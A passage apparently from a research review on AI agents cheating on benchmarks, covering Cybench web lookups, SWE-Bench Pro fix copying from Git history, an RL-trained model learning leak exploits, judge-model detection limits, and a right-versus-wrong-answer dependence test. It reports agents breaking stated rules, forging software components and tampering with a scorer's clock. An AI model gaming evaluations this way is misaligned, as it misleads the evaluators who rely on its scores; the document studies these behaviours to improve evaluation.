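There is some evidence that reference solutions help reviewer models label runs correctly. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) reports that its reviewer models often mistook legitimate solutions for unintended ones, particularly on CTF challenges, and became much more reliable once they also received write-ups and solution files. Cybench supplies a solution script for every challenge, so someone could relabel its runs using the scripts and count how many labels change. Cybench would be a good place to start because it has the largest unsupported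 share of the four benchmarks, at 31.0%.

To check the labels, Milner and colleagues had security researchers judge 92 cases again without seeing the label or the three events. The researchers agreed with the label on 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the undemonstrated exploits. If the sample had the same mix as the full set, it contained about 15 undemonstrated exploits, and agreement on 13 of 15 is compatible with a true rate from 62% to 96%.

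The overall verified share is more reliable than the individual labels. If the researchers were right in every disagreement and the same error rates held throughout, about 50 of the 770 genuine solves would lose their label and about 20 of the 151 exposed flags would gain it, lowering the verified share from 72.9% to roughly 70%. In a second check, a model scored the reconstructions at 98.3 out of 100, but this adds little evidence because the model came from the same family as the judge whose work it was scoring.

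### Agents that searched for the solution

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode examined whether agents did anything during a run that they shouldn't have. They ran 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty, each under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The baseline prompt contained nothing about cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or the solution. The severe prompt listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Every agent had a web search tool. One model hardly acted under the standard prompt, so the researchers dropped its 23 runs from the analysis.

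A Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge read each transcript, and a program scanned it for suspicious patterns. The judge reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled any that remained unresolved. The review checked whether the agent had searched the web for a published solution or searched its working environment for the flag or the evaluator's files. Searching for a general technique was allowed.

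| Prompt | Runs | Clean passes | Cheated passes | Cheated share of passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 506 | 132 | 78 | 37.1% |
| Standard | 483 | 174 | 30 | 14.7% |
| Severe | 506 | 174 | 11 | 5.9% |

The judge's instructions treat the search itself as the violation, even if it returns nothing. A pass therefore counts as cheated even when the agent found nothing and then solved the challenge on its own, so the 37.1% isn't the share of flags that agents copied.

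The other two rows suggest that agents often cheated on challenges they were able to solve. Between the baseline and the severe prompt, cheated passes fell by 67 while clean passes rose by 42, so agents could often get the flag themselves when they would otherwise have gone looking for it. GPT-5.4 passed 10 challenges at baseline, only 2 of them cleanly, and Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. Under the standard prompt it passed 9 cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20. Each model attempted each challenge only once per prompt, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs can differ by about 4 challenges out of 23 by chance, but both increases are larger than that. If the extra clean passes came from real work, clean passes at baseline are a poor measure of what these models can do. Some may instead have come from flags recalled from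 training, for which the audit has no category.

Agents seem to have needed the write-up to pass a few of the challenges. On three of them (partial-tenacity, robust-cbc and failproof), all 20 baseline passes involved cheating. The 129 runs of the same three challenges under the other two prompts produced only one clean pass.

One run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 is harder to classify. The agent spent more than 200 messages trying to get past a filter on a web server, then searched for the challenge by name. It found the trick it was missing in a write-up, adapted it, and took the flag from the server. Dreadnode's audit counts this as a cheated pass, but under the rules of CTF-ABACUS it looks like a genuine solve, because the flag came from the target after an exploit. A method that traces only the flag will miss that the agent copied the idea behind its attack.

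The Dreadnode labels are also less well validated than CTF-ABACUS's. Kouremetis and colleagues didn't test their judge on cases with known answers before using it. While developing the pipeline, they noticed that the judge missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average run had about 111. They added the pattern-matching program to address this. But if both miss the cheating, the run is labelled clean without further review, and nobody has measured how often this happens. Some of the smaller findings are also uncertain. In a shorter version on the company's website, Kouremetis (2026) claims that the prompts increased cheating in four models, whereas the full paper treats such increases as indistinguishable from noise.

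### Why the rates on Cybench differ a hundredfold

Earlier audits of Cybench found far less cheating. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, reported successful cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs. Kouremetis and colleagues report that the 2026 Meerkat study found 16 cases in 464 successful runs, or 3.4%.

| Audit | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hamin and Edelman | Successes due to a flag or walkthrough found online | All logs | 0.3% |
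| Meerkat | Successes by searching for public write-ups or overwriting tests | Successful runs | 3.4% |
| Milner and colleagues | Flags with no executed attack or verified derivation | Recovered flags | 31.0% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline | Passes with any forbidden search or probing | Passes | 37.1% |

Different denominators account for some of the gap. Dividing Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes by all 506 baseline runs, as CAISI would, lowers the rate to 15.4%, which is still about fifty times CAISI's figure.

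Much of the remaining difference between the audits is probably due to what each one counted. Dreadnode counted attempts, while CAISI counted a run only if the online material had led to the success, and people confirmed every case. CAISI found only four such runs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Hamin and Edelman call the figure a lower bound because their tool for reviewing transcripts can miss cases.

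The agents' tools matter as well. CAISI's agents reached write-ups through general coding tools, whereas Dreadnode gave its agents a search tool. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested this more directly by adding web search to D-CIPHER and running it on a different set of challenges, NYU CTF Bench. The success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. If each rate covers three models on 180 challenges, solves rose from 68 to 130, an increase of 62, which is fewer than the 71 attempts at cheating in the logs. In 63 of those attempts, the agent copied the flag outright. Milner and colleagues used D-CIPHER in its default form, without the added search tool. Of their 1,056 flags, 9 were recalled and only 8 were looked up.

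The 31.0% and 37.1% in the table are therefore close only by coincidence. Dreadnode's figure mostly reflects web searches, which occurred in 161 of the 167 baseline runs with any cheating. CTF-ABACUS found hardly any lookups across all four benchmarks combined.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the earlier rates may also have been low because other evaluators' standard prompts already discouraged cheating. Their own results show that prompts can have this effect. But this can't explain the CAISI figure, because CAISI admits that its Cybench prompts did not prohibit looking up flags or walkthroughs. The age of the models is a more likely factor, since CAISI's logs came from models from 2025 or earlier.

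The same challenge can produce different results in different audits. In Milner and colleagues' study, all six models got the flag for robust-cbc because it was exposed. In Dreadnode's 65 valid runs of the same challenge, agents passed only 6 times, each time with signs of cheating. Far more of them would have found the flag if it had been exposed there too, so it seems to have leaked in one installation and not in the other. These rates therefore reflect a particular set-up as much as they reflect Cybench or the models.

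### When nobody forbade the search

Dreadnode's baseline prompt did not restrict which of their tools agents could use, including web search, so it is unclear whether using any of them counts as cheating.

For the purposes of measurement, CAISI's *Background* counts an action as cheating if it went against the evaluator's intent, whatever the prompt said and whatever the model understood. If an agent passes a hacking test by finding the answer online, the test has not measured hacking, and models that respect the spirit of the task are at a disadvantage. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses a narrower definition, in which the action has to be out of scope for the task or against its explicit rules. AISI can apply this definition because it gives each of its tasks a scope and a set of rules. Dreadnode's baseline had neither, so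 it's hard to say what the definition would imply there.

The security researchers don't treat searching as suspect. Lee and colleagues note that human players normally begin by looking up related vulnerabilities and techniques, and they use the word "cheating" only for relying on a write-up. When Zhang and colleagues introduced Cybench, they included web search among the agent set-ups they tried.

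I think the disagreement is mostly about the word "cheated", which implies both that the score is misleading and that the model broke a rule. If an evaluator allows unrestricted web access, write-ups are authorised inputs, and an agent that reads one breaks no rule. The score is still misleading, because it partly measures how well the agent finds write-ups. "Looked up" would be a better label for these runs, and it would lose nothing that matters for provenance.

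The results under the other prompts support keeping the two claims apart. A short instruction cut the cheated passes from 78 to 30, so just stating the rule apparently corrected a good part of the baseline behaviour. Under the severe prompt, 11 cheated passes remained even though the agents had a list of forbidden actions. In 7 instances under that prompt, the model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. The prompts also worked much better against web cheating than against agents probing their own environment. Runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, while runs with probing went from 15 to 29 under the standard prompt and 20 under the severe one.

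Even with explicit rules, it can be unclear what a model thought was allowed. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, despite the rules. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and AISI acknowledges that some may have genuinely misunderstood.

Evaluators can avoid much of the argument by changing the test. CAISI has added missing rules to several of its prompts, and it now limits internet access in its security tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live competitions with new challenges that had no write-ups yet. The agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. Some of that gap may come from solutions the models had seen in training, but the live challenges may also have been harder.

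## Coding agents that copied an existing fix

Open-source programmers publish their bug fixes, which gives benchmark designers a large supply of realistic tasks with known solutions. The designers of SWE-bench and its successors take a bug report from a public project, roll the code back to the version just before the fix, and ask an agent to repair it. They grade the agent's patch (its changes to the code) with the tests from the original fix. SWE-Bench Pro originally had 731 public tasks from 11 projects, and Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised it in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*.

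The answer to such a task is public before the test begins. It's on GitHub, where these projects keep their code, and in later releases of the software. It's often in the agent's working folder too, because the projects track changes with Git. Git stores each change as a commit, and rolling the files back to an old version doesn't delete the later commits. An agent can search the commit history for words from the bug report, open the commit that contains the fix, and copy it. A programmer facing a new bug can't do this, because nobody has written the fix yet.

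### What Cursor found in 731 runs

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a 2026 audit by Cursor, which sells coding tools and has its own coding model, Composer 2.5. ("Reward hacking" means earning a high score through a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.) The audit covered 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 in its "max" setting. A judge model was given the task and the full trace of each attempt, but was not shown whether the attempt had passed. It classified 57% of the runs as cases where the agent found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word, and 9% as cases where the agent took the fix from the Git history. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix.

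Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter set-up. It replaced each project's history with a single commit before the agent started and blocked network access except to a list of package registries, the sites where programmers download software components. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The two results for Opus suggest that much of the copying was unnecessary. Runs that retrieved the fix account for 63% of the 87.1% score, or about 55 percentage points, but the score fell by only 14 points. If the other runs went as well as before, the model could solve about three quarters of the tasks on which it had copied the fix. Dan and colleagues report a similar figure for an unnamed frontier model, which copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. It still solved 237 of them (68%) when it couldn't access GitHub.

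The effect on comparisons between models may matter more. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in Cursor's standard set-up and by 6.0 points in the strict one, with both in their max setting. Composer 2.5 scores slightly above GPT-5.4 in the standard set-up and 3.6 points below it in the strict one.

Jain concludes that newer models hack far more than older ones, although the gaps were generally smaller for GPT models. But when Dan and colleagues left the network open for Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, only 25 of its 642 runs downloaded the task's own repository. The two studies used different agent software and may have used different prompts. Jain notes that hacking attempts increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

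Cursor has a commercial interest in this subject, and Jain writes that it prefers benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. He doesn't report checking the judge against human labels. But the audit's results were unfavourable to Cursor, whose own model had the largest gap on SWE-Bench Pro, and other groups have found the same leak. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that Git history alone inflated SWE-Bench Pro scores by up to 6.9 points. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested eight models on SWE-bench Multilingual before and after removing later commits. None improved, and Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points. On the same benchmark, Opus 4.7 fell by between 1.6 and 5.1 points under Cursor's strict set-up, which also restricted internet access, so the size of the drop depends a lot on how the evaluators run the agent.

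### A sudden jump during training

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how Poolside, a company that develops coding models, ran into the leak while training one with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Over one weekend, the SWE-Bench Pro score of Poolside's Laguna M.1 model jumped by 20%, to about 64%, putting it above much larger models on the public leaderboard. The team became suspicious because no other benchmark showed a similar jump.

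The Git history let agents find existing fixes. In one run, the agent searched every commit, including future ones, for a term from its task, then displayed the full change from the most relevant result.

After Poolside removed the later history, the agents kept looking for the fix. Some tried to download the project from GitHub, and when Poolside blocked GitHub, agents turned to web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries. In one run, the agent tried to download a published release of Astropy, the astronomy library it was supposed to repair. Not all of these attempts worked. Adams and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt forbidding online solutions and copying from elsewhere in the project's history. This reduced the copying but didn't end it, as in Dreadnode's security tests.

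Some cases are hard to classify. In one task, an agent had to reconstruct a program that renders images. It found smallpt, a small published renderer that had inspired the task but wasn't its solution. Adams and colleagues don't want to dismiss this as cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is a key engineering skill.

### CAISI's review procedure

Most evaluators don't have time to read hundreds of long traces, so they use judge models for a first pass. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes one such system.

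1. The evaluators write a rubric for each benchmark. It lists the known ways to cheat, with examples of what to count and what not to count, and ends with an "other" category.
2. They give the rubric and the full transcript to the reviewer models, together with the run's score and the intended solution. For SWE-bench, the intended solution is the original fix.
3. Three reviewer models read the run separately. For each kind of cheating that applies, a reviewer gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It can add a flag if the cheating led directly to the success.
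4. The system averages the reviewers' confidence, and an average of 5 or more counts as a detection.

A run with reviewer scores of 8, 7 and 2 counts because its average is 5.7. A run with scores of 10, 2 and 2 averages 4.7 and doesn't count, even though one reviewer was certain. Averaging removes much of the random error, but low scores can also cancel out the score of the only reviewer that noticed something.

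The message numbers let a person go straight to the evidence. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives another reason to require them: reviewer models make fewer false claims when they have to cite passages. CAISI started with deliberately overzealous reviewers, for example by asking them to flag any internet search, and then reduced the false alarms. When reviewers disagreed, CAISI rewrote the unclear rule.

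CAISI's reviewers struggled to work out from the transcript whether a run had passed, so CAISI told them. Cursor withheld the result from its judge. Withholding the result stops the judge from treating a pass as a sign of copying, but a reviewer needs to know the result to decide whether the copying caused the run to pass.

In logs from five models on SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark in the family, CAISI confirmed only two successes that came from reading newer code, both by o3. Opus 4 opened some future commits but never the one with the fix. The two successes were about 0.1% of the logs, compared with Cursor's 63% of successes. Differences between the models probably explain much of the gap, since even Opus 4.6 lost less than a point in Cursor's strict set-up.

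### How accurate the reviewers are

METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, built a dataset called MALT to measure how well judge models spot this kind of behaviour. It contains 10,919 agent transcripts, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. On the reviewed runs, the best judge separated reward hacking from honest work with an AUROC of 0.96. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the honest runs, it caught 87% of the hacked ones.

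At those rates, about 97% of the flags would be correct if 63% of runs copied the fix, but fewer than 2% would be correct if only 0.1% did. A judge this accurate could therefore support Cursor's finding on its own, provided it did equally well on Cursor's runs. CAISI was looking for something much rarer, so it needed people to confirm each case.

Judges may do better on MALT than they would on other examples of reward hacking. METR found MALT's natural examples partly by searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack" and by looking into odd scores, so they are probably easier to spot than most. Judges still missed some obvious ones. One judge gave a suspicion score of 0 to a run in which the agent was supposed to make a program faster. The agent instead slowed the scorer's clock by a factor of a thousand and explained the trick in a comment in its code.

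Judges did much worse in Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write realistic coding sessions, some with subtle hacks and some that only looked suspicious, and kept 517 after human review. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 0.45 on single sessions and 0.63 when it could compare several. These are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for hacked and honest sessions. The dataset splits almost evenly between the two, so a coin toss would score about 0.5.

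The judges were especially poor at identifying information leakage and tool abuse, the categories closest to looking up a fix. They also tended to excuse a hack if the agent had been open about it or the user had accepted the result. Yet the three best judges agreed 90.9% of the time, so a panel like CAISI's gives little protection against mistakes its members share.

Reviewers also rely on the agent's written reasoning, which may be missing or misleading. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, collected 3,632 runs in which agents exploited flaws in command-line tasks, along with 2,352 honest runs. Without the reasoning, the judge's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.92. That looks like a small loss, but Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, give the detection rates at a threshold that flags 5% of honest runs:

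| What the judge could read | Share of hacks caught |
| --- | --- |
| Everything, including the prompt that told the agent to hack | 82% |
| The reasoning, without that prompt or explicit mentions of hacking | 62% |
| Only the commands and their output | 44% |

The drop from 62% to 44% better measures what the reasoning contributes, because evaluators don't normally tell agents to hack. A small detector that Belenky and colleagues trained depended on the reasoning even more, and its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.62 without it.

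In MALT, hiding the reasoning made little difference to the detection of reward hacking, though METR had few suitable runs to test this on. Copied fixes are probably among the easier cases to detect, because the command that opens the commit or the web page stays in the trace whatever the agent writes about it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a solution in a monitored folder, so that software records any access directly.

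### When the patch looks like the original

If a trace contains no lookup, a reviewer can still compare the agent's patch with the original fix. Gupta and colleagues use a measure of this kind to follow how agents approach a solution. In simplified form, it is

D = 1 − |A ∩ F| / |F|,

where A is the set of changes in the agent's patch and F is the set in a patch known to work. If the known patch has six changes and the agent has made four of them, D is 0.33. It reaches 0 when the agent's patch includes all six. Gupta and colleagues take the smallest distance to any of several working patches, since a bug can have more than one good fix.

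A distance of 0 doesn't prove that the agent copied. Many bugs need only one changed line, and most competent programmers would write the same one. The task description can also steer agents towards the original fix. Dan and colleagues found instructions that walked through the original patch file by file. A model may also have memorized the fix during training, in which case the patch will match even though the agent looked nothing up.

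A large distance between a patch and the published fix doesn't prove independence either. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that successful patches often had little in common with the published fixes, and takes this as a sign that the agents wrote their own code. This is good evidence against word-for-word copying, but an agent can also read a fix, understand it and write its own version.

### Running the task again without the source

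A rerun with the suspected source removed tests whether the agent can succeed without it. This test doesn't require a judge model or depend on what the agent writes in its reasoning. CAISI mentions an early example from Scale AI, which blocked a site that hosted many benchmarks and saw performance drop by about 15%. But a rerun can't establish what happened in the original run, because an agent that passes again may still have copied the first time.

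A score can also fall for innocent reasons, such as chance. An agent that solves a task once may fail it the next time, so some of the 114 solves that didn't hold up without GitHub might have been lost anyway. The number of tasks that go from fail to pass helps estimate how many. Dan and colleagues describe a separate repair of SWE-Bench Pro in which one model lost 186 passes and gained 15 after the designers closed the leaks. If closing the leaks had made no difference, losses and gains should have been about equal. Chance therefore probably explains about 15 of the losses, but not the other 171 or so.

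Another cause is that a block can cut off legitimate help and make honest attempts fail. Agents in CAISI's tests used the internet mostly to install software, and Poolside's agents had good reasons to read other libraries' code on GitHub. Cursor limited this problem by leaving package registries open, but registries also carry later releases that include the fix, so its strict scores may still reflect some copying. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline.

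Evaluators could separate these causes by also rerunning the attempts that involved no lookup. A net loss among those attempts can't come from the missing fix, so it gives a rough estimate of how much the lost help matters. Jain reports only overall scores, which don't allow this comparison. Cursor also removed the history and the open internet together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

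Closing the network can lead to new shortcuts. In Dan and colleagues' tests, some agents that couldn't download a fix altered stored software components or supplied forged ones instead. These changes didn't appear in the patch, but they could affect the grade because the tests ran in the same environment. Dan and colleagues now block all network access during the run except to the model, and they test each patch in a fresh copy of the environment. Opus 5 still solves 99.4% of their 642 revised tasks. Looking up fixes online can't account for that score, though remembering them might account for part of it.

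### How to score a flagged run

After a reviewer confirms that an agent cheated, the evaluator still has to decide how to score the run. METR (2026) found in June how much this decision can matter when estimating a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

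The table gives METR's three estimates with their 95% intervals. The last column shows the same rules applied to Jain's figures for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro.

| Rule for flagged runs | GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | Opus 4.8, tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 32% |
| Discard | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 75% to 95% |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | 87% |
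| Run again without the source | not reported | 73% |

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. This measures how often a model succeeds by permitted means, but it understates what the model can do. Under this rule, Opus 4.8 scores less than half of what it scores in the strict rerun. Counting those cheating runs as successes measures whether a model can pass by any means, which is rarely what the benchmark is for.

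Discarding the flagged runs assumes that they would otherwise have gone like the rest. If agents cheat mostly on hard tasks, the remaining runs will be on easier tasks than the full set. In METR's case, discarding flagged runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which is why the interval is so wide. The range for Opus is wide because Jain doesn't say how many runs found the fix both online and in the history, which leaves unclear how many failed runs a reviewer would discard. The actual figure is probably near the lower end, since a copied fix normally passes. METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement.

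CAISI suggests discarding flagged runs when they are rare and marking them as failures when they are common. That works for a leaderboard, as long as the prompt stated the rule that the agent broke. To find out what a model can do, it's better to rerun the flagged tasks without access to the source and score the new attempts. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should publish two scores, one counting flagged runs as failures and the other counting them as successes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that would mean reporting a time horizon between 11 hours and more than 270 hours.

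## Supplying a right or a wrong answer to see whether the score follows

A trace can show that an agent saw the answer before it replied, and a rerun without the source can show how the agent does on its own. Neither shows that the agent used what it saw, because it may already have worked out the answer when it opened the page, or it may not have trusted the page. *Exposure* to an answer means that the agent saw it during the run, which a log can record. *Dependence* means that the agent's reply or score would have been different if the source had given a different answer, and testing for it takes an experiment.

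### Search agents that met the benchmark's answers

Agents that search the web run into this problem by accident, because people post benchmark questions online with their answers. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "search-time contamination" for cases where a search returns material derived from the test itself that gives clues to the answer.

In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) describe several such runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. In one, the agent had to find the years an African author worked as a probation officer. It guessed that the question came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording, and found a dataset record whose answer matched its final reply. But it had already found the same years in independent sources. In another run, the agent opened a record on Hugging Face,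 a site that hosts datasets, and wrote that the record gave the answer directly. A third agent read a complaint on GitHub that BrowseComp had misspelled an answer. It repeated the corrected spelling in its reasoning, but the judge still marked its reply wrong, and Pang and colleagues could not establish why.

All three agents met the benchmark's answer. Only the second run offers good evidence of dependence, and that evidence is the agent's own statement.

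Pang and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed when they blocked the leaks. Of the five agents they compared, Agents-A1 had the highest share of leaked runs (11.2%), and its accuracy on them fell from 91.6% to 46.5%. Apodex-mini's accuracy on its leaked runs fell only from 81.0% to 76.2%. Agents-A1 therefore lost about half of its successes on these runs and Apodex-mini about one in seventeen, although both had sought the same kind of material.

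Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a similar check. An improved detector flagged 11 BrowseComp answers from a multi-agent set-up as unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 answers for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 5 were still correct after the rerun. In the single-agent tests, Anthropic marked flagged answers as wrong instead of rerunning the questions. Three such answers lowered Opus's score by 0.24 points, so marking all 11 multi-agent answers wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points.

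The widest gap between exposure to the answers and effect on the score comes from *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Gemini Deep Research answered 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on 60 of them it visited a page that contained both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Since it missed only three questions without search, web pages can account for at most three of its correct answers, unless its answers vary a lot between runs.

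As with the coding reruns, this doesn't show that Gemini didn't use the 60 pages. If the pages had contained wrong answers, the score might have dropped sharply or not at all.

### Why comparing and blocking aren't enough

The simplest way to estimate the effect of a leak is to compare accuracy on questions where the agent came across the answer with accuracy on questions where it didn't. Han and colleagues made this comparison for three search agents from the company Perplexity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, the agents found a Hugging Face copy of the test for about 3% of the questions. Accuracy on those questions was more than 10 points higher for one agent and 20 points higher for another. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was slightly lower on the exposed questions than on the rest.

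The two groups of questions may differ in difficulty, though. An agent is likely to search longer when it finds a question hard, which makes it more likely to find a copy of the test. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the exposed questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%, and the rerun also showed an effect for one agent on GPQA that the comparison between groups had hidden. If the 15% means percentage points, the effect on a whole benchmark is still only about half a point, because so few questions were exposed.

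Comparing an agent's answers at different points in a run has its own problems. Wang and colleagues compared the tentative answers of another agent, Tongyi Deep Research, before and after it found a leaked answer. On MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, 19% were correct before and 79% after. But they counted turns with no tentative answer as wrong, which lowers the first figure. Some leaked pages also listed the answer options in a different order, so the agent at first picked the wrong option and corrected itself a turn or two later.

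Blocking a site can cut off legitimate help, as in the coding tests. It also sends the agent to other sites, where it may find a better source or another copy of the answer. Luo and Peng add that any extra source, even one with a wrong answer, can change what an agent does. Their test, AcquaBench, leaves the source in place and changes only the answer.

### The same question in three versions

AcquaBench uses questions from HotpotQA, each of which comes with a set of Wikipedia paragraphs. The agent answers every question under three conditions:

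- **CLEAN:** the agent can search only the benchmark's own paragraphs.
- **GOLD:** Luo and Peng add a sentence with the right answer to one of the paragraphs.
- **SHAM:** they add the same sentence to the same paragraph, with a wrong answer in place of the right one.

If the score rises from CLEAN to GOLD, the cause may be the right answer or the sentence that contains it. The sentence repeats words from the question, which can move the paragraph up the search results. It may also lead the agent to read that paragraph more closely or stop searching sooner. The SHAM sentence can have the same effects, so it is a better control than an unaltered paragraph. Other researchers apply the same idea to false facts in retrieved passages and to wrong answer keys given to AI tutors.

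Let C, G and S be 1 when the agent succeeds on a question under CLEAN, GOLD and SHAM, and 0 when it fails. The two main measures are averages over all questions:

GOLD minus CLEAN = mean(G − C)

GOLD minus SHAM = mean(G − S) = mean(G − C) + mean(C − S)

The first estimates how much supplying the right answer changes the score. The second estimates how much the score depends on whether the supplied answer is right or wrong. As the expansion shows, the second adds any gain from the right answer to any loss from the wrong one.

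Here is an invented example with ten questions.

| Questions | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | right | right | right | The agent solves the question and isn't misled |
| 5 and 6 | right | right | wrong | The agent can solve it but follows the added sentence |
| 7 and 8 | wrong | right | wrong | The agent needs the supplied answer |
| 9 | wrong | right | right | The extra sentence helps, whatever answer it contains |
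| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | Nothing helps |

The agent gets 6 right under CLEAN, 9 under GOLD and 5 under SHAM. GOLD minus CLEAN is 30 points, which includes question 9, where the supplied answer made no difference. GOLD minus SHAM is 40 points, which excludes question 9 but includes questions 5 and 6, which the agent could solve without help. Both differences are too high, because only two of the ten questions needed the supplied answer.

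A third measure, which Luo and Peng call *conditional net rescue*, gets closer. It is the GOLD success rate minus the SHAM success rate, counting only the questions that the agent failed under CLEAN. In the example, the agent failed four questions, of which GOLD rescued three and SHAM one, so net rescue is 50%. Restricting the measure to failures removes questions like 5 and 6, since a wrong answer can't cause a failure on a question that the agent had already failed.

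### Results with the answer in one source

Luo and Peng drew 150 HotpotQA questions and could write a suitable sentence for 135 of them. They took each wrong answer from another question, matching it to the right answer in broad type and length. They tested three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). Each model answered each question through document search, a lookup tool, a memory store and messages to a helper agent, giving 540 attempts per model and condition. These four channels use the same search engine and return the same paragraphs in different formats, so they aren't independent tests. Luo and Peng therefore calculate their intervals by resampling whole questions.

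| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD minus CLEAN | GOLD minus SHAM | Net rescue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 | 25.9 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 | 23.9 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 | 19.1 | 37.7 |

The last three columns are in percentage points, and none of their 95% intervals includes zero. The smallest gap between GOLD and SHAM is 19.1 points (95% interval 13.5 to 24.8). The scores depended on whether the supplied answer was right.

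The wrong answer's harm accounts for part of that gap. It pulled each model 7 to 8 points below its CLEAN score, which is about 30% of the gap for the two smaller models and 40% for the largest. Also, because the benchmark's own paragraphs support the right answer, the GOLD sentence agrees with the rest of the evidence and the SHAM sentence contradicts it, a difference that the design can't remove.

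In one question, Llama had to name the screenwriter of Alain Resnais's second film. Under CLEAN it gave three wrong names. Under GOLD, with the added sentence, it correctly answered Alain Robbe-Grillet. The SHAM sentence gave the screenwriter as "Oldham County", and Llama repeated that. This is strong evidence that it was following the sentence, but it also shows a weakness in the wrong answers. A better model would probably not repeat the name of a county, even if it would have repeated a plausible false name. GOLD minus SHAM could then understate how much the model depends on the added sentence.

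Luo and Peng also checked whether the style of the added text explained the result. They removed the fixed title, the unusually short documents and the repeated question wording, and reran Llama on document search alone. It scored 40.7% under CLEAN, 63.0% under GOLD and 38.5% under SHAM. The gap between GOLD and SHAM was about as large as before, but this time nearly all of it came from the right answer raising the score.

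On 38 questions, the added sentence gave the right answer in another form, such as "Peachtree St." for "Peachtree Street", and Qwen2.5-32B's score fell 10.5 points below its CLEAN score. The scoring program compares words with the reference answer and accepts a partial match only at an F1 of 0.80 or more. "Peachtree St." gets 0.5, so a model that copied it faithfully would fail. A low score under GOLD therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored the source.

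### Results with the answer split across two sources

In a further test with 36 questions, no single source contained the whole answer. One question asked who a film was dedicated to, and one source named "Key-fbbab9ed". Under GOLD, the key denoted Sam Phillips in another source, and Qwen2.5-32B found and combined the two. Under SHAM, the key denoted St. Vincent, and the model replied that the evidence didn't specify an answer.

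Llama scored 11.8 points higher with the right key (GOLD) than with the wrong one (SHAM), and Qwen2.5-32B scored 14.6 points higher, with intervals of 2.8 to 21.5 and 5.6 to 25.0. Luo and Peng correctly conclude that scores still depend on the supplied answer when it is split, but the gap arose differently in the two models. Llama gained 13.9 points from the right key and lost nothing to the wrong one. Qwen gained only 4.2 points from the right key, which could be chance, and lost 10.4 to the wrong one. Most of Qwen's gap therefore came from the wrong key making it miss questions it could otherwise answer, so there is little evidence that a split leak would inflate its score.

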